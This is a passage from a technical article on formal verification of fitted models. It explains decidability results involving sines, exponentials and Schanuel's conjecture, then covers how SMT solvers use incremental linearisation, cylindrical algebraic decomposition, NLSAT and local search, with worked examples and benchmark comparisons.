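All these proofs need unbounded inputs. Between 0 and 100, sin(πx) is zero only at the 101 whole numbers, so a program can try them all. For sines over a bounded range, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved a decidability result that depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) states the result for the real numbers with addition, multiplication, the exponential function, and sine and cosine restricted to an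 interval from 0 to n. If the conjecture is true, this theory is decidable for every n. That is enough for the collision task, because every input there has a lower and an upper limit.

Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, write that undecidability persists on bounded domains, but their argument uses arbitrary computable functions, a far larger class than polynomials and sines. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, leave open the bounded case with addition, multiplication and sine, but consider undecidability plausible. A proof of undecidability for those three operations would also refute Schanuel's conjecture.

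Decidability also depends on whether a model multiplies inputs and sines together, as the undecidable models do. According to *Decidability bounds for Presburger arithmetic extended by sine* (2022), the theory of the real numbers with addition, order and an unrestricted sine is decidable under Schanuel's conjecture. A model with rational weights that only adds core inputs and sines of core inputs falls within this theory, even if the inputs are unbounded.

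### Exponentials and Gaussian bumps

Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, which he had proved decidable, remains decidable when the exponential function is added. The question, open since the 1950s, matters for Gaussian bumps, which are exponentials of polynomials, and for neural networks. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that verifying networks with several common smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

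The obstacle shows up even in equations with no unknowns. Poonen gives the example

e^(e^r) + e^s + t = 0,

where r, s and t are given rational numbers. If the left side isn't zero, a program that computes more and more digits will eventually find that out. If it is zero, the digits go on looking like zero and the program never knows when to stop. Schanuel's conjecture rules out accidental identities of this kind. It concerns any k complex numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that none is a sum of rational multiples of the others. Among these k numbers and their exponentials, the conjecture says, at least k satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients that connects them.

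Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory with the exponential function is decidable if the conjecture holds. Under the same assumption, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new proof in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, showing that a certain list of axioms is enough to prove or disprove every statement in the theory. A program can then decide any statement by generating proofs from the axioms until it proves either the statement or its negation.

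Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm relies on Schanuel's conjecture only to guarantee that it finishes. As *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) notes, any answer it returns is correct whether or not the conjecture is true. This is preferable for verification to the reverse, because a false conjecture could delay the answer but could not produce a false proof.

Restricting the inputs to a box doesn't remove the obstacle, because Poonen's equation has no inputs. Unconditional results exist for smaller fragments. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) covers polynomial constraints that can also require a variable to be a whole-number power of a fixed number such as e. This fragment is too restrictive for a Gaussian bump, whose exponent varies continuously.

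The table lists the results for regions that linear inequalities describe.

| Features | Theory | Exact counterexample query |
|---|---|---|
| Core inputs only | Linear real arithmetic | Polynomial time |
| Steps and hinges | Linear real arithmetic with case splits | NP-complete |
| Squares and products of two inputs | NRA | NP-complete |
| Polynomials of any degree, splines | NRA, with case splits for splines | ∃ℝ-complete, so decidable |
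| Exponentials and Gaussian bumps, with or without polynomials | Real arithmetic with the exponential function | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| Core inputs and their sines, without products | Real addition with sine | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| Sines multiplied by polynomials | Real arithmetic with sine | Undecidable for unbounded inputs; in a box, decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |

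### What the worst case means for a fitted model

Unless P = NP, every exact solver will take too long or give up on some quadratic models. But this limit applies to the class as a whole, so a solver may still verify a particular fitted model quickly.

The three-feature collision model, w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2·x3 + w3·sin(x1), can be minimized without a solver even though it contains both a product and a sine. Because x1 never appears in the same term as x2 or x3, the two parts can be minimized separately. Over the collision box, x2·x3 ranges from 0 to about 0.062, and the sign of w2 determines which end gives the lower value. The part that depends on x1 has its minimum at x1 = 0, at x1 ≈ 0.287, or where its slope w1 + w3·cos(x1) is zero. The cosine only decreases over this range, so there is at most one such point unless w1 and w3 are both zero. Finding the minimum therefore takes at most three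 evaluations. Adding a feature such as x1·x3 would rule out this method because the two parts could no longer be minimized separately.

Undecidability is also less of an obstacle when the inputs are confined to a box. If the slope of f has a known bound, a program can evaluate f on finer and finer grids, starting with one like the eleven-point grid in the small example. The grid values and the slope bound enclose the true minimum in an interval that shrinks towards it. The program will eventually determine whether the minimum is above or below the required limit t, unless the two are exactly equal, in which case it may run forever. They are equal in the small example when the requirement is f(x) ≥ 0.25. This requirement is true, but no grid can prove it, because the slope bound always allows a slightly lower value between the grid points, whereas quantifier elimination proves it easily.

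Franek and colleagues call a statement robust if small changes to its functions don't affect whether it is true. For example, sin(x) = 0 has a solution between −1 and 1, and still does if the 0 changes slightly. The equation sin(x) = 1 has a solution between 1 and 2, but has none if the 1 is made even slightly larger. They argue that engineers want robust designs because manufacturing errors and approximations affect every real system. By that standard, a controller that meets its safety condition with no margin isn't safe enough.

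Robustness makes an answer possible but not quick, because the number of grid points still multiplies with every added input. The maximum cut model remains hard despite its wide margin: its minimum is always a whole number, and the best division beats the next-best value by at least 1. Gao and colleagues proved that the query over a box remains NP-complete even if the solver may err by a small fixed tolerance, although that tolerance makes the query decidable for sines and exponentials without relying on a conjecture.

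## How an SMT solver combines logic with linear approximations

An SMT solver can answer many nonlinear queries using only logic and linear arithmetic. It starts from a loose linear relaxation and tightens it wherever it finds a solution that violates the original nonlinear constraints. It also handles conditions joined by "or", which a linear program cannot express.

### Splitting the work between logic and arithmetic

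Most SMT solvers combine a SAT solver with a theory solver. The SAT solver treats each arithmetic condition as a true-or-false statement and looks for truth values that make the whole formula true. The theory solver then checks whether any numbers satisfy all the chosen conditions at once. For linear conditions over the real numbers, it can use a version of the simplex algorithm. If no numbers fit, it returns a set of conditions that cannot all hold, and the SAT solver adds a clause (conditions or their negations joined by "or") that forbids this combination.

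This design is known as DPLL(T), after the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland algorithm for SAT, or as CDCL(T), after its modern successor, conflict-driven clause learning. The T stands for the theory. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026) outlines how CDCL works. The SAT solver guesses some truth values and derives others from clauses in which all but one of the conditions are false, since the remaining one must then be true. After a conflict, the solver learns a new clause and goes back to a point where that clause forces a value. If a conflict doesn't depend on any guess, the formula has no solution.

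The example from Ehlers's course shows the exchange. The formula requires x + y > 3, x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2, and either x < 2 or y < 2. The SAT solver must accept the first three conditions, and it guesses x < 2 to satisfy the fourth. Over the real numbers, the theory solver finds x = 1.5 and y = 2, so the answer is "sat".

Over the integers, the same guess fails:

1. An integer below 2 is at most 1. With y ≤ 2, the sum is at most 3, which contradicts x + y > 3. The SAT solver learns that x + y > 3, y ≤ 2 and x < 2 can't all hold.
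2. The formula requires x + y > 3 and y ≤ 2, so x < 2 must be false. The "or" then forces y < 2.
3. Now y is at most 1 and x is at most 2, so the sum is again at most 3. This conflict involves no guess, and the answer is "unsat".

The clause learned in step 1 leaves out x ≤ 2 because that condition played no part in the conflict. In a formula with hundreds of conditions, such a short clause rules out every combination that contains the three conflicting conditions.

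### Writing a model for the solver

A query about a basis-function model has four parts: the input ranges, the feature definitions, the weighted sum and the negated requirement. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language, operators come before their arguments. The small example looks like this:

```
(set-logic QF_NRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const z Real)
(declare-const f Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x) (<= x 1.0)))   ; input range
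(assert (= z (* x x)))                 ; feature
(assert (= f (+ (- z x) 0.5)))         ; weighted sum
(assert (< f 0.2))                     ; negated requirement
(check-sat)
```

QF_NRA stands for quantifier-free NRA, meaning without "for all" or "there exists". The correct answer is "unsat", which proves f(x) ≥ 0.2.

The SMT encoding of the three-feature collision model contains ranges for five inputs, a fixed value for the sixth, the definitions z1 = x2·x3 and z2 = sin(x1), the weighted sum, and a condition that the predicted distance is small enough to count as a collision. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018) tested solvers on such problems in *Incremental Linearization for Satisfiability and Verification Modulo Nonlinear Arithmetic and Transcendental Functions*. They used an extended version of SMT-LIB because the language had no standard notation for sine or the exponential function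 at the time.

Both queries are conjunctions, so every condition must hold and the SAT solver initially has no choices to make. Other models introduce choices. To prove that the aircraft system always issues its first advisory, the solver must check whether the second, third, fourth or fifth score can reach the first. One SMT query replaces four LPs. Spline terms also introduce choices. If z = max(x − c, 0), then either x ≤ c and z = 0, or x > c and z = x − c.

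A conditional requirement may add no cases. For example, Kumar's earthquake rule is that a distant site with weak shaking should not be classified as endangered. A counterexample is again a conjunction: the site is distant, has weak shaking and is classified as endangered. The cases in that study come from the model's step functions. A condition with an "or" in its premise, or a query that checks several requirements together, would add more cases.

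### The refinement loop

The method that adds linear constraints on demand is called incremental linearisation. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2017), in *Invariant Checking of NRA Transition Systems via Incremental Reduction to LRA*, applied it to systems that change over time, and their 2018 paper covers products, sines and exponentials. The loop has four steps:

1. Replace each nonlinear term, such as x·y or sin(x), with a new variable that can take any value.
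2. Solve the resulting linear problem. If it has no solution, neither does the original, because every real solution would also solve the linear problem.
3. Otherwise, take the solution as a candidate and compute the true value of each nonlinear term. If all of them match, the candidate is a real solution.
4. If they don't match, add a lemma: a linear condition, possibly with cases, that is true of the real function but false for the candidate. Return to step 2.

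In the small example, z replaces x², and the negated requirement is z − x + 0.5 < 0.2. Suppose the solver already has the lemma z ≥ 0, since a square is never negative, and that it always returns the candidate with the lowest value of z − x + 0.5.

| Round | Candidate | True x² | New lemma | Lowest z − x + 0.5 with the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1, z = 0 | 1 | z ≥ 2x − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | x = 0.5, z = 0 | 0.25 | z ≥ x − 0.25 | 0.25 |
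| 3 | none | – | – | – |

After two lemmas, the linear problem has no solution. This proves the requirement, and the last lemma even shows that f never drops below 0.25.

A real SMT solver may return any solution of the linear problem, not just the lowest. In the second round, x could be anything between 0.3 and 0.7. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, the tangent at that point completes the proof. Otherwise the solver needs at least one more round.

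### Finding real counterexamples

If the requirement were f(x) ≥ 0.3, x = 0.5 would violate it, since f(0.5) = 0.25. But step 3 would reject the candidate x = 0.5, z = 0 because z should be 0.25. A solver can avoid this by ignoring z and evaluating the original formula at the candidate's inputs. *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota, 2026) presents qfn2l, a solver for whole-number problems that makes this check first.

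Cimatti and colleagues also search near the candidate. For each product, they fix one of the two factors at its candidate value, which makes the product linear, and solve again. For example, if x·y = 10 and both inputs are between 2 and 4, the candidate x = 2, y = 4 with product 10 is wrong because 2·4 = 8. Keeping y = 4 and letting x vary gives x = 2.5, which satisfies the equation. The search covers only a few lines through the candidate, so it can miss solutions elsewhere.

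### Lemmas for products

For a product z = x·y, Cimatti and colleagues use these kinds of lemma:

| Lemma | Condition |
|---|---|
| Zero and sign | z is zero exactly when x or y is zero, positive when they have the same sign, and negative when they have opposite signs |
| Symmetry | x·y = y·x, and reversing the sign of one factor reverses the sign of z |
| Monotonicity | if both factors of one product are at least as large in size as those of another, so is the product |
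| Tangent at (a, b) | z = a·y if x = a, and z = b·x if y = b; z > b·x + a·y − a·b if x − a and y − b have the same sign, and z < b·x + a·y − a·b if they have opposite signs |

Suppose a candidate gives the product of 2 and 3 as 7, and the product of 3 and −4 as 5. The sign lemma excludes the 5 because factors with opposite signs have a negative product. Monotonicity excludes the combination of 7 and 5 because 3 and −4 are larger in absolute value than 2 and 3 but are assigned a smaller product. The tangent lemma at (2, 3) excludes the 7 because, when the first factor is 2, the product must be twice the second factor, and twice 3 is 6.

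The tangent lemma follows from the identity x·y − (b·x + a·y − a·b) = (x − a)(y − b). It has the same form as the McCormick inequalities but uses the candidate's values instead of the ends of the input ranges. For a square, y = x and b = a, which gives the tangent z ≥ 2a·x − a² from the small example.

Tangents to a square give only lower bounds. If a candidate's z is too high, the tangent lemma at x = a corrects the value only at that point, and the next candidate can be just as wrong at a nearby point. Cimatti and colleagues therefore track the range that earlier points span and add tangent planes at its mixed corners, such as (0, a). For a square, such a plane gives the chord as an upper bound, so z < a·x whenever 0 < x < a.

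This "if" gives the SAT solver something to decide even when the original query was a conjunction. For x³ − x², which needed a separate chord for x² on each half of the interval, the SAT solver decides whether x lies above or below 0.5, and the theory solver uses the matching chord.

A lemma is true of the function itself, so it stays valid when the SAT solver moves to another case. Cimatti and colleagues give the example x² + y² ≤ 2, where x and y are each at least 1.1 or at most −1.1, which makes four cases. Two tangents for x² and two for y², at 1.1 and −1.1, are enough to show that each square is at least 1.21. The sum is therefore at least 2.42, which rules out all four cases.

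### Lemmas for sine and exponential

The linear solver computes with exact fractions, but the sine or exponential of a fraction is almost always irrational, so the solver can't store the true value or the slope of the tangent there. Cimatti and colleagues enclose the function between two polynomials with rational coefficients, obtained from its Taylor series around 0. For a Gaussian bump one width from its centre, the solver must evaluate exp(−1), about 0.3679. This value lies between the results of the Taylor polynomial of degree five, 11/30 (about 0.3667), and the one of degree six, 53/144 (about 0.3681).

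If the candidate's value falls outside these bounds, it is wrong, so the solver adds a lemma. If it falls inside, the solver may have to compute tighter bounds to decide.

The type of lemma depends on how the function bends. The exponential bends upwards, so a value that is too low calls for a tangent to the lower polynomial, while a value that is too high calls for chords of the upper polynomial. For example, if a candidate has x = 2 and exp(x) = 3, the solver can add

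exp(x) > 155/21 + (331/45)·(x − 2).

At x = 2 the right-hand side is about 7.381, just below the true value of 7.389. Between 0 and π the sine bends downwards, so its tangents lie above the curve and its chords lie below it.

Before adding a tangent or a chord, the solver tries simpler lemmas. For the exponential, these lemmas state that it is positive, increases, equals 1 only at 0, and is never below x + 1. For the sine, they state that within one period it has a known sign, rises and falls on known intervals, and stays below x when x is positive. The bound sin x < x is already close in the collision box, where x1 is small.

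Because the sine repeats, the solver needs tangents and chords only between −π and π. It introduces a second variable in that range that differs from the original argument by a multiple of 2π and so has the same sine. Since π is irrational too, the solver starts with the bounds 333/106 < π < 355/113 and narrows them when necessary. The solver can rewrite cosines and logarithms in terms of sine and exponential, so they need no separate lemmas.

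To confirm that a counterexample is real, the solver fixes the inputs, computes bounds for every sine and exponential, and checks whether the formula holds for all values within those bounds. If it does, it also holds for the true values, so the solver doesn't need to compute them exactly.

### When the loop does not end

The loop may never finish, so in practice a solver stops at a time or memory limit. Cimatti and colleagues give the example x·x = 2. Its solutions are irrational, but the linear solver produces only rational candidates, so each one fails and leads to another lemma. A counterexample to f(x) ≥ t doesn't have to be irrational when f is a continuous model over a box with rational limits, because if f is below t at some point in the box, it is also below t at rational points nearby. The loop may still fail to find one of them.

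Proofs can also run forever if the requirement holds with no margin. In the small example, the tangent at x = 0.5 proves f(x) ≥ 0.25, and no set of other tangents does. The loop found this point only because it lies halfway between 0 and 1. If x runs from 0 to 0.9 instead, the lowest candidates are 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625, 0.50625 and so on. Each new candidate lies halfway between two earlier tangent points, and the sequence approaches 0.5 without reaching it. The proven bound approaches 0.25, but the solver always finds another false candidate. The original requirement, f(x) ≥ 0.2, still takes only two tangents, at 0.9 and 0.45, which raise the bound to 0.23.

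The candidates in such a run also become fractions with more digits, which slow down exact arithmetic. MathSAT, the solver in which Cimatti and colleagues implemented the method, rounds long fractions to simpler ones and increases the precision over time. This rounding could happen to produce 0.5.

### Benchmark results and current use

Cimatti and colleagues compared MathSAT with other solvers on the 11,354 polynomial problems in the SMT-LIB collection, allowing 1,000 seconds per problem. CVC4 used an independent implementation of incremental linearisation, while Z3 and Yices used exact algebraic methods. About three fifths of the problems were pure conjunctions from MetiTarski, a theorem prover for inequalities.

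| Solver | Answered "sat" | Answered "unsat" | Solved without the MetiTarski problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 3,514 | 5,338 | 3,445 |
| CVC4 | 3,050 | 5,322 | 3,383 |
| Yices | 4,817 | 5,057 | 2,929 |
| Z3 | 4,883 | 5,039 | 2,920 |

The two linearising solvers returned the most "unsat" answers, which prove that a requirement holds, but they were weaker at finding solutions. The methods also complemented each other, since MathSAT solved 317 problems that no other solver except CVC4 could. Cimatti and colleagues suggest that many practical problems are mostly linear, or have a proof that doesn't need the exact nonlinear function.

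On 2,512 problems with sines and exponentials, MathSAT gave 1,198 "unsat" and 58 "sat" answers. The interval solver dReal gave 761 "unsat" answers. MetiTarski proved 536 problems from its own collection, compared with MathSAT's 299, but it can't handle formulas with "or".

In 2026, Gallego-Hernández and colleagues tested current solvers on the same 2,512 problems, including MathSAT and cvc5 (the successor to CVC4), which both use incremental linearisation. Their extension of Yices, which adds polynomial lemmas instead of linear ones, gave 954 "unsat" answers, 44 more than MathSAT. It was far ahead in the first ten seconds, but MathSAT almost caught up by the time limit. They conclude that linear lemmas may converge more slowly but scale better. dReal, for example, proved only 643 problems unsatisfiable this time, so the totals of the two studies are not directly comparable.

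These collections come largely from program analysis, control systems and mathematical inequalities, so they don't show how quickly a solver would verify a fitted regression model.

Researchers have also extended the method to whole-number problems. Frohn and Giesl (2024), in *Satisfiability Modulo Exponential Integer Arithmetic*, adapted it to exponentials, and Dančo and colleagues improved the lemmas for powers. Dančo and colleagues represent x³ with a single variable, rather than building it from two products, and bound it by lines through the origin. For instance, if x ≥ v ≥ 0, then x³ ≥ v²·x. The solver qfn2l solved 585 of 1,100 mathematical problems, many of them about sums of cubes, while none of Z3, MathSAT, Yices and cvc5 solved more than 171. Over all 25,444 problems, it solved 14,011, behind Z3 with 19,205 and MathSAT with 16,377. The line bounds also hold for real inputs, so they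 could help with models that use high powers, but the tests covered only whole numbers.

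## Exact algebraic methods for polynomial features

When every feature is a polynomial, a solver can work with the curves directly instead of enclosing them in straight lines. It computes the finitely many places where the curves touch, cross or go to infinity. Between those places, each constraint in the query stays either true or false, so the solver needs only one test point for each stretch. The answer is exact even if a requirement holds with no margin, but the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of core inputs.

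### Dividing the inputs into cells

The classic method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins introduced in 1975. It divides the input space into regions called cells, in which no polynomial in the query changes sign. Each condition therefore has the same truth value throughout a cell, so testing one point per cell answers the query.

With one input, the cells are the roots of the polynomials and the intervals between them. In the small example, a counterexample must satisfy 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x² − x + 0.3 < 0. The quadratic has no real root, so the only dividing points are the ends of the range. The solver tests x = 0, 1/2 and 1, where the quadratic equals 0.3, 0.05 and 0.3. The quadratic is therefore never negative on this range, which proves f(x) ≥ 0.2 there.

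Proving the tighter requirement f(x) ≥ 0.25 algebraically takes hardly any more work, although no grid can prove it and the tangent method can run forever on it. The quadratic becomes x² − x + 0.25, which has a single root at 1/2. It is zero there and positive at the other test points, 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, so the requirement holds.

For an example with two inputs, take the model f(x, y) = x·y on the disc x² + y² < 1, with the requirement that f never exceeds 1. A counterexample must satisfy

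x² + y² < 1 and x·y > 1.

The constraint 2xy > x² + y² has no real solution, because (x − y)² ≥ 0. If x², y² and xy are treated as independent variables, however, setting x² and y² to 0 and xy to 2 satisfies it. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) proves that no real solution exists, and it doesn't need to be given the inequality (x − y)² ≥ 0 to do so.

It starts with projection, which removes y. Imagine a vertical line that moves across the plane from left to right. The circle x² + y² = 1 and the hyperbola x·y = 1 meet this line at certain heights. As x changes, the order of these heights can change in only three ways:

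- Two heights on the same curve merge, after which they may vanish. This happens where the discriminant is zero. For the circle, the discriminant is 4(1 − x²), which is zero at −1 and 1.
- A height runs off to infinity. This happens where the factor in front of the highest power of y is zero. For x·y − 1, that factor is x, which is zero at 0.
- Heights on two different curves meet. This happens only where a polynomial called the resultant is zero. Here one can find it by putting y = 1/x into the circle's equation and multiplying by x², which gives x⁴ − x² + 1. Writing u for x² turns this into u² − u + 1, whose discriminant is −3, so it has no real root and the curves never meet.

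Projection therefore splits the x-axis into seven cells: the points −1, 0 and 1, and the four intervals around them. The next step, lifting, picks a sample value of x from each cell and substitutes it into the original conditions, leaving conditions on y alone.

| Cell | Sample x | x² + y² < 1 requires | x·y > 1 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | −2 | y² < −3, impossible | y < −0.5 |
| x = −1 | −1 | y² < 0, impossible | y < −1 |
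| −1 < x < 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 < y < 0.87 | y < −2 |
| x = 0 | 0 | −1 < y < 1 | 0 > 1, impossible |
| 0 < x < 1 | 0.5 | −0.87 < y < 0.87 | y > 2 |
| x = 1 | 1 | y² < 0, impossible | y > 1 |
| x > 1 | 2 | y² < −3, impossible | y > 0.5 |

No value of y meets both conditions in any row, and the order of the heights is the same throughout each cell, so the requirement holds on the whole disc. A complete CAD would also cut each vertical strip along the curves, producing 35 cells in the plane.

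With more inputs, projection removes one variable at a time until one is left. Lifting then brings the variables back in reverse order, sampling at the roots and between them. Some roots are irrational, so the solver stores √2, for instance, as the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2, and narrows the interval whenever it needs more precision. Algebraic methods can therefore solve x·x = 2, on which incremental linearisation can loop forever.

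### Doubly exponential cost

*More is Less* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the computation in CAD to resultants. If two polynomials have degree d in every variable, their resultant can have degree 2d² in each remaining variable. The next projection takes resultants of those resultants, so the degree bound roughly squares each time. For polynomials of degree 2 in each of five inputs, the bound rises to 8, 128, 32,768 and about 2.1 billion over four projections. The number of polynomials grows similarly, because every pair can have its own resultant.

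For n variables, the degree and the running time can grow doubly exponentially, like d^(2ⁿ), so each additional variable doubles the exponent. No CAD algorithm can avoid this in general, because for some sets of polynomials even the smallest possible CAD has doubly exponentially many cells.

But a counterexample query doesn't require a full CAD. Because the query belongs to ∃ℝ, it can in theory be decided in singly exponential time. A solver can also stop at the first cell where all the conditions hold and skip cells that can't affect the answer.

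A solver can often skip cells without volume, such as isolated points and curves. If all conditions are strict inequalities (< or >), the points close enough to any solution are also solutions, so some cell with volume contains one. A variant of CAD called OpenCAD builds only the cells with volume. In the disc example, it needs four of the seven intervals and points on the x-axis, and 12 of the 35 cells in the plane. For a polynomial of degree four in five variables, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid SMT-NRA Solver*, count about 2,000 cells in a full CAD and fewer than 100 in OpenCAD.

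The query for a polynomial model can often take this strict form. If the requirement is f(x) ≥ t, the violation f(x) < t is already strict. The box's bounds can be made strict too, because f is continuous and any violation on the edge of the box has others just inside it. An input with a fixed value, like x4 in the collision task, must first be replaced by that value.

### Learning from a failed guess

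NLSAT, which Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura published in 2012, uses the mathematics of CAD but builds cells only as needed. It belongs to the model-constructing satisfiability calculus (MCSAT) framework. An MCSAT solver assigns numeric values and truth values in a single search, instead of leaving the numeric values to a separate theory solver. Z3 and Yices use this approach for polynomials.

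NLSAT assigns values to variables one at a time. Once x has a value, every condition on x and y becomes a condition on y alone, and the roots of its polynomial determine which intervals of y satisfy it. In *clauseSMT*, Wang (2024) calls these intervals the condition's feasible set. If the feasible sets of all conditions overlap, the solver picks a value for y from the overlap and moves on to the next variable. If they don't, the value chosen for x was wrong.

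In the disc example, suppose that NLSAT guesses x = 1/2. Then y must lie between −0.87 and 0.87 and also be above 2, which is impossible. It would be hopeless to exclude only the value 1/2, since infinitely many others remain. NLSAT therefore projects the conflicting polynomials as CAD does and looks for the nearest roots on either side of the guess. They are 0 and 1, so the failure at one point rules out the whole interval (0, 1). The solver records this as a clause:

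x² + y² ≥ 1, or x·y ≤ 1, or x ≤ 0, or x ≥ 1.

The conditions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 don't appear in the original query. NLSAT has to introduce them to describe the cell. If the solver next tries x = 2, the disc condition alone rules out that value, and the solver adds a clause that excludes x > 1. It continues until the clauses exclude every value of x, which proves the query unsatisfiable.

In this small query, NLSAT may have to refute the same seven cells as CAD. It has an advantage when the query contains conditions that play no part in a conflict. Suppose the query also requires x + y < 10. The line x + y = 10 crosses the hyperbola at x ≈ 0.10 and x ≈ 9.90, so CAD now splits the x-axis into eleven cells. But the conflict at x = 1/2 doesn't involve the new condition, so NLSAT still rules out all of (0, 1) in one step.

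With more variables, the boundaries of a cell can be curved. For example, if the condition is x² + y² + z² < 1 and NLSAT has guessed x = 0 and y = 2, then z² would have to be less than −3, so no z works. The discriminant with respect to z is zero on the circle x² + y² = 1, and the guess lies above that circle. NLSAT therefore rules out every point above the upper half of the circle for x between −1 and 1.

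Newer versions also compute fewer resultants per conflict. Promies and colleagues check only whether other curves can cross the cell's boundary, since crossings between curves outside the cell don't matter. This method fails if substituting the guessed values makes a polynomial zero everywhere, as x = 0 does for x·y. The solver can detect this and switch to a slower method that always works.

A conflict can also come from a bad choice within a clause, a set of conditions joined by "or". Spline features introduce many of these. In an example from Wang, y must lie in [−4, −2] or [2, 4], and also in [−6, −5] or [1, 5]. A solver that chooses the first interval of each pair finds no common value, although any y from 2 to 4 satisfies both clauses. Wang's solver, clauseSMT, combines all the alternatives and picks a value that satisfies every clause before choosing the matching conditions. On the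 SMT-LIB collection of polynomial problems, it found more satisfiable instances than Z3, cvc5 and Yices.

### Covering the line with excluded intervals

The solver cvc5 combines incremental linearisation with a relative of NLSAT called cylindrical algebraic coverings. Like NLSAT, this method guesses values one variable at a time and generalises each failure to an interval of excluded values. It keeps a list of these intervals for each variable instead of turning each failure into a clause for the SAT solver. When the intervals cover the whole real line, no value is left for that variable, and the method goes back to the previous variable.

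At x = 1/2 in the disc example, the condition x·y > 1 excludes every y up to 2, and x² + y² < 1 excludes every y from about 0.87 upwards. These two intervals overlap, so they cover the entire y-axis. They still overlap as x changes, provided both endpoints exist and neither passes the other. That can fail only where the discriminant, the leading factor or the resultant is zero, which again gives the interval (0, 1). The method adds this interval to its list for x and tries another value of x. When the list covers the whole x-axis, the answer is "unsat".

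A CAD would divide the line x = 1/2 into seven cells, because the curves meet it at three heights. The covering needs only two intervals and doesn't use the lower half of the circle. The saving is larger when there are many polynomials and a few of them are enough to rule everything out.

### Smaller cells that cost less

Large cells exclude more of the search space, but computing their boundaries can take longer than exploring several smaller cells. Promies and colleagues therefore replace complicated boundaries with simple ones. If a high-degree polynomial bounds the cell in the direction of y, they add a polynomial y − c, where c lies between the guess and the true boundary. The resultant of y − c with any other polynomial is that polynomial with c in place of y, so the degree doesn't grow.

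The sphere example shows the effect, although its boundary is too simple to need replacing. For the guess x = 0 and y = 2, the line y = 3/2 could replace the circle, so the solver would rule out only the points above the line. A next guess of y = 1.2 would fall between the line and the circle and fail for the same reason. Another line at y = 1.1 would leave a smaller gap, and the process could repeat forever. Promies and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of simplified boundaries. In their best version, the solver at first simplifies only polynomials of degree three or more, and it raises this minimum by one for every five simplified cells.

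They tested this in the solver SMT-RAT, which tries several faster ways to explain a conflict before it constructs a cell. It needed cell construction for only 1,684 of the 12,154 polynomial problems in SMT-LIB. With a one-minute limit per problem, the solver solved 58 more of these using the simple boundaries than using the original method, 30 of them satisfiable and 28 unsatisfiable. Many problems that had taken several seconds or run out of time now finished in under a second.

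Promies and colleagues also tried more accurate boundaries, using sloping lines that follow the curve and chains of two, four or six straight pieces. These did worse than the simpler boundaries and only slightly better than the original method, possibly because their coefficients were long fractions that slowed down later calculations. Adding simple polynomials made almost no difference to the covering method, which solved 9,975 of the 12,154 problems with them and 9,964 without. Promies and colleagues suggest that NLSAT benefits more because its clauses contain the boundaries, so simpler boundaries speed up every later check, and because its logical reasoning makes up for the smaller cells.

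### Searching only for counterexamples

A solver that only looks for counterexamples doesn't have to examine every cell. Local search starts with a number assigned to every input and changes the assignment step by step. One of its most effective moves is the cell jump, in which the solver chooses a direction, finds the roots of the polynomial in a violated condition along that line, and moves past a root to a place where the polynomial has the right sign. The solver takes the jump that most improves a score measuring how far the violated conditions are from being true.

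This search gets stuck when no available line leads to a better point. Ding and colleagues extend it from lines to planes. In their example, the conditions are

x² + y² < z² and (x − 3)² + y² + (z + 0.5)² < 7,

and the search is at (0, 0, 2), where only the first condition holds. Changing x alone can't help, since the first condition needs x < 2 and the second needs x > 2.13. If x and z may change together, the search can reach (1.5, 0, 1.6), which satisfies both. To find such points, the method gives one violated condition with two free variables to an MCSAT solver, which is quick for so few variables.

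Their solver, HELMS, starts with this local search. If the local search fails, HELMS continues with MCSAT, which can call it again for the variables that still have no value. HELMS switches to OpenCAD when the search seems to have visited many unsatisfiable cells. MCSAT and OpenCAD can prove that there is no solution, so HELMS can answer both "sat" and "unsat". The current version accepts only strict inequalities.

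| Benchmark set | HELMS | Z3 | Yices | cvc5 | MathSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-LIB problems (2,139) | 2,125 | 2,128 | 2,120 | 2,095 | 1,770 |
| Random problems of degree 20 to 30 (100) | 100 | 17 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Problems with special mathematical structure (21) | 17 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Total (2,260) | 2,242 | 2,156 | 2,149 | 2,103 | 1,773 |

The time limit was 60 seconds. HELMS led overall because of the random problems, all of which have solutions, but it trailed Z3 slightly on the standard collection. On problems that HELMS and an established solver could both solve, HELMS was generally slower, perhaps because it is a prototype written in Mathematica. The local search found 1,653 of HELMS's 1,654 "sat" answers. Of the 588 "unsat" answers, 580 came from the MCSAT stage and 8 from OpenCAD.

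GANRA, a solver from March 2026, looks for solutions by gradient descent on a graphics processor (GPU). It turns the conditions into one function that measures how badly an assignment violates them (Brix, Walczak and colleagues, 2026, *Using GPUs and LLMs Can Be Satisfying for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic Problems*). For example, a condition p(x) ≤ 0 contributes max(p(x), 0), and an equation p(x) = 0 contributes |p(x)| minus a small tolerance, or zero if that is negative. The solver adds up the contributions and runs gradient descent on the sum from 10,000 random starting points at once.

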